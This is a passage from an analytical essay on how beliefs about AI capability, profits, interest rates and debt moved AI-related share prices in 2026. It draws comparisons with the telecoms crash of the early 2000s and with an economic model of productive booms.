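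The plug-ins were less clearly news about capability, because they packaged Claude's existing abilities for particular jobs. Shares in security companies also fell when Anthropic released a security tool on 20 February, although Google and OpenAI already had products with similar functions. On these days, investors mostly learned that Anthropic meant to sell directly to the software companies' customers. If investors had been wrong before, they were wrong largely about which companies would earn the money.

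*Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, a Dow Jones story on Morningstar, supports this reading. According to the story, the threat is to the tools that automate lawyers' work, which Thomson Reuters was counting on for growth, not to its legal database, which a better model can't easily replace.

Many investors had changed their minds before the plug-ins came out. Thomson Reuters had already lost nearly half its value over the previous year, and an analyst at National Bank of Canada cut his target price for the shares from C$300 to C$190 that week. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributed the wider fall in software shares to fears about coding tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The plug-ins probably sped up a correction that was already under way.

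Evidence from later in the year supports the fear about capability more than the fear about sales. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) examines whether companies had started to build their own software with coding agents instead of buying it. The 50% time horizon of leading agents has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and a search found 575 possible open-source alternatives to commercial products. Yet purchased software took a larger share of US investment than before. In a survey of organisations, 32% of respondents had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build the product themselves, but nobody knows how much those purchases were worth or how well the replacements work.

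Investors were therefore right that agents would substitute for some software. They may have been too pessimistic about how soon customers would stop buying it, or may have been pricing in losses that will come after 2026.

### An event study of 31 companies

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, tried to measure how news about AI agents affected different kinds of company. Gong was interested in old business software, much of it written in the 1960s language COBOL, which banks still use and Anthropic says its agents can modernise. News that agents can do this should hurt companies that maintain old systems, like IBM and Accenture, but companies that own them, such as banks and insurers, might gain because replacing them would become cheaper.

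The study covers eight of the first kind, 16 financial companies, and seven large software and cloud companies for comparison. It uses three dates in 2026: 27 January, when Anthropic held a webinar; 24 February, the day after IBM's shares plunged on the COBOL news; and 5 March, when Anthropic released a report on jobs. The table shows average abnormal returns from the day before each date to the day after.

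| Group | 26–28 January | 23–25 February | 4–6 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 service companies | −2.2% | −6.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 financial companies | −1.0% | −2.6% | −3.1% |
| 7 comparison companies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gong measured returns against the comparison group instead of the whole market, so that group's own returns are zero. The group includes Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit, which AI agents also threaten, so the study can't show how much software shares themselves lost. News about companies in the group also moved the benchmark on 24 February, when Anthropic announced its connections to Salesforce and Intuit.

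Nearly all of the service companies' February loss came on the 23rd, when Anthropic promoted its COBOL tools and IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000. The companies lost 5.5 points that day and only 0.9% from the 24th to the 25th. This timing makes it more likely that the news caused the loss, but IBM alone accounts for around a quarter of the group's average.

Gong also tested whether being a service company mattered after accounting for how often each company's filings mention old technology. Service companies did 2.6 percentage points worse, with a t-statistic of −1.95, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because the standard errors assume that the 31 companies' returns are independent, while shares in similar companies tend to fall together on the same news. The number of mentions had no clear effect.

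The financial companies fell on all three occasions, and fell most in March, when the service companies barely moved. Gong suggests that investors had started to worry about the cost of reorganising around AI. That may be so, but a rise would have been just as easy to explain. The study's three windows also exclude the plug-in sell-off on 3 February. Gong calls the results exploratory, and they are best read as a sign that investors distinguish between business models when they react to news about agents.

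### Do profits and interest rates matter more?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that beliefs about capability have little influence on AI share prices. On this view, prices mostly follow profits and interest rates, and journalists explain the moves afterwards in terms of AI progress.

The arithmetic of valuation supports the sceptic. About three-quarters of the value in Peterson's calculation comes from cash the labs would earn after year ten. If a lab earns $1 in year ten and that amount then grows by 2% a year for ever, everything after year ten is worth

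1.02 / [(r − 0.02) × (1 + r)^10]

today, where r is the discount rate. That comes to $1.94 at a rate of 15% and $1.65 at 16%. One extra percentage point therefore takes more than a tenth off the value of the whole company, even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

The events of November 2026 also support the sceptic's view. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a reposted Reuters story, attributed the fall to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors thought would slow the building of data centres. High interest rates had already made it harder for smaller AI companies to raise money. Neither the election result nor the interest rates gave investors new information about what AI can do. The market had almost returned to its earlier level within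 a week, according to Choe's *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (2026), so the fall also doesn't meet the test for a correction.

A worse sell-off followed in the week of 16 November, when companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). News about capability was good that week. OpenAI and Google released GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and METR published its results on week-long tasks. Strong new models can hurt rival labs, but Nvidia, which sells chips to most of them, led the swings. At its lowest point, the S&P 500 was more than 11% below its October record, and by 1 December it was 5.3% below, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

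A share price that seems to rise because of a model's capability may have risen for another reason. On 30 November, Alphabet gained 7.35% after the investment bank Jefferies ranked Neon among the top frontier models, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). But Artificial Analysis had already ranked Neon third almost two weeks earlier. Anthropic, by then a listed company, rose 15.9% the same day, which is hard to explain if investors had decided that Google was pulling ahead. The Jefferies note may have helped Alphabet, but a general rebound in AI shares explains both rises more easily.

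The next day's gains had more to do with sales. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that AMD rose 8.4% after the robotaxi company Waymo chose its processors, and that the chipmaker Cerebras rose 17% after announcing a partnership with Nvidia. The data security company Rubrik lost more than 13% despite good results, because its forecast disappointed investors. Amazon unveiled an open-weight model called Ergo and gained 1.45%, hardly more than the Nasdaq's 1.31%.

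Interest rates can't explain everything either. On that day traders saw nearly a 90% chance of a rate rise in December and bond yields went up, but AI shares rose while higher yields weighed on other shares. A change in rates also can't explain why Thomson Reuters fell around 16% on a day when the Nasdaq-100 fell 1.6%.

The sceptic's case is therefore strongest for the market as a whole. Beliefs about AI show up more clearly in how differently companies' share prices move on the same day. These beliefs also affect prices through expected profits. For example, an investor who cuts a forecast of Thomson Reuters' profits because AI agents have improved is responding to both capability and profits.

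### Internet traffic in the 1990s

The telecoms crash of the early 2000s shows how damaging a wrong belief about growth can be when companies act on it. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. That same year, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T's research laboratory estimated in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* that traffic was doubling about once a year.

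Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 12.6 in a year. A company that believed the claim would expect nearly 2,000 times as much traffic after three years, while one that accepted Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate would expect eight times as much.

The claim had been roughly true for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when the web was taking off. In *Internet Traffic Growth: Sources and Implications* (2003), Odlyzko found that traffic then roughly doubled each year, and he traced much of the myth to the telecoms company WorldCom and its internet business, UUNet. Government officials, analysts and journalists kept repeating the claim. An investor who had read it in ten places might have felt sure of it, even though reports with the same origin share the same bias, like the leaderboards in the earlier example.

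Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, and most of it was still unused when their shares collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002. That July, Michael Powell, the head of the US telecoms regulator, told the Senate that the industry had lost about $2 trillion in market value.

The better estimate had been public for about two years before telecoms shares peaked in 2000, so evidence against a belief doesn't always bring a quick correction. The false growth rate was one of several causes of the crash. Too many companies had built networks along the same routes, new equipment let each fibre carry far more data, and WorldCom had falsified its accounts. People eventually used much of the fibre, but by then many of the original investors had lost their money.

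The comparison with AI is useful but limited. METR's estimate of how fast AI capability is growing rests on published tests, and outsiders have checked it, whereas the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was supported by little more than repetition. Computing for AI has also been scarce, while much of the fibre carried no traffic before the crash. An exaggerated forecast of how much customers will pay for AI, which no leaderboard measures, would be a closer equivalent to the traffic myth.

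### Can a boom leave something behind?

Caballero argues that asking whether AI shares are a bubble is too simple. In his model, overvalued shares can finance investment that makes the economy permanently richer, even though the shares later fall.

1. Investors overestimate the return on AI equipment, so its price rises.
2. High prices encourage companies to build more of it.
3. AI shifts income to the owners of capital, whose extra saving lowers long-run interest rates, as in Caballero's explanation of falling bond yields.
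4. Lower rates make it worthwhile to keep a larger stock of equipment.

The economy in the model can settle at a low or a high level of capital, with a threshold between them. Investors with correct beliefs would never pay enough to move it from the low level to the high one, so the boom happens only if investors are too optimistic. If the economy passes the threshold before their optimism fades too far, share prices still drop, but the equipment and the higher wages remain. If investors learn of their mistake too soon, prices crash and the economy drifts back to the low level.

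Oddly, the model implies that better information could do harm, because if investors learn quickly, the boom ends before it has funded enough equipment. A more accurate leaderboard could have this effect if it helped investors learn the true return on AI, but most leaderboards are too far removed from profits to help much.

Caballero doesn't estimate where the threshold is or whether the real economy is near it, and his figures are only illustrations. A crash could undo much of what the boom built within a few years, because data-centre equipment may wear out much faster than fibre, which can stay in the ground for decades. If a quarter of the remaining equipment wears out each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, only 42% would be left three years after companies stopped replacing it.

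The model also leaves out lenders. In the model, owners of capital fund the boom by consuming less and bear the loss when prices fall, while wages never drop below their starting level. Real companies borrow, and people can lose their jobs when an indebted company fails.

### When lenders share the mistake

The Bank of England's recent warnings focus on debt. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) said companies would probably finance about half of AI investment with outside money, mostly debt. In July 2026 the Bank added that the investment would pay off only if companies could use AI profitably, build the infrastructure and keep raising money, according to Hedgeweek.

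The Bank of England went further on 26 November in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thought that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread. According to Morningstar, it expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before. The Bank puts their debts and other commitments, many of which don't appear on their balance sheets, at more than $4 trillion.

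Circular financing can turn one wrong forecast into several losses. Suppose a cloud company buys a stake in a lab, the lab uses the money to rent the cloud company's computers, and the cloud company borrows against the rental contract. If the lab then sells less than everyone expected, the stake loses value, the lab may stop paying rent, and the lender may not be repaid. Peterson notes that some investors in OpenAI and Anthropic sell them computing. He also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030, money it would have to raise from people who still believed in its future sales.

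The Bank's officials wrote that frontier capabilities had kept growing, and did not suggest that AI was less capable than investors thought. They worried about how much of the investment would turn into earnings. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had warned on 9 November that markets might overvalue the returns or that profits might arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). The European Central Bank also listed high AI valuations among its concerns that month, alongside public debt and geopolitical tensions, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

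In November, some hedge funds made the swings in share prices larger by selling shares to reduce their borrowing, but other markets were not much affected. The Bank thinks that in a more severe fall, investors who had lost money on AI shares might also have to sell government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for governments with no connection to AI.
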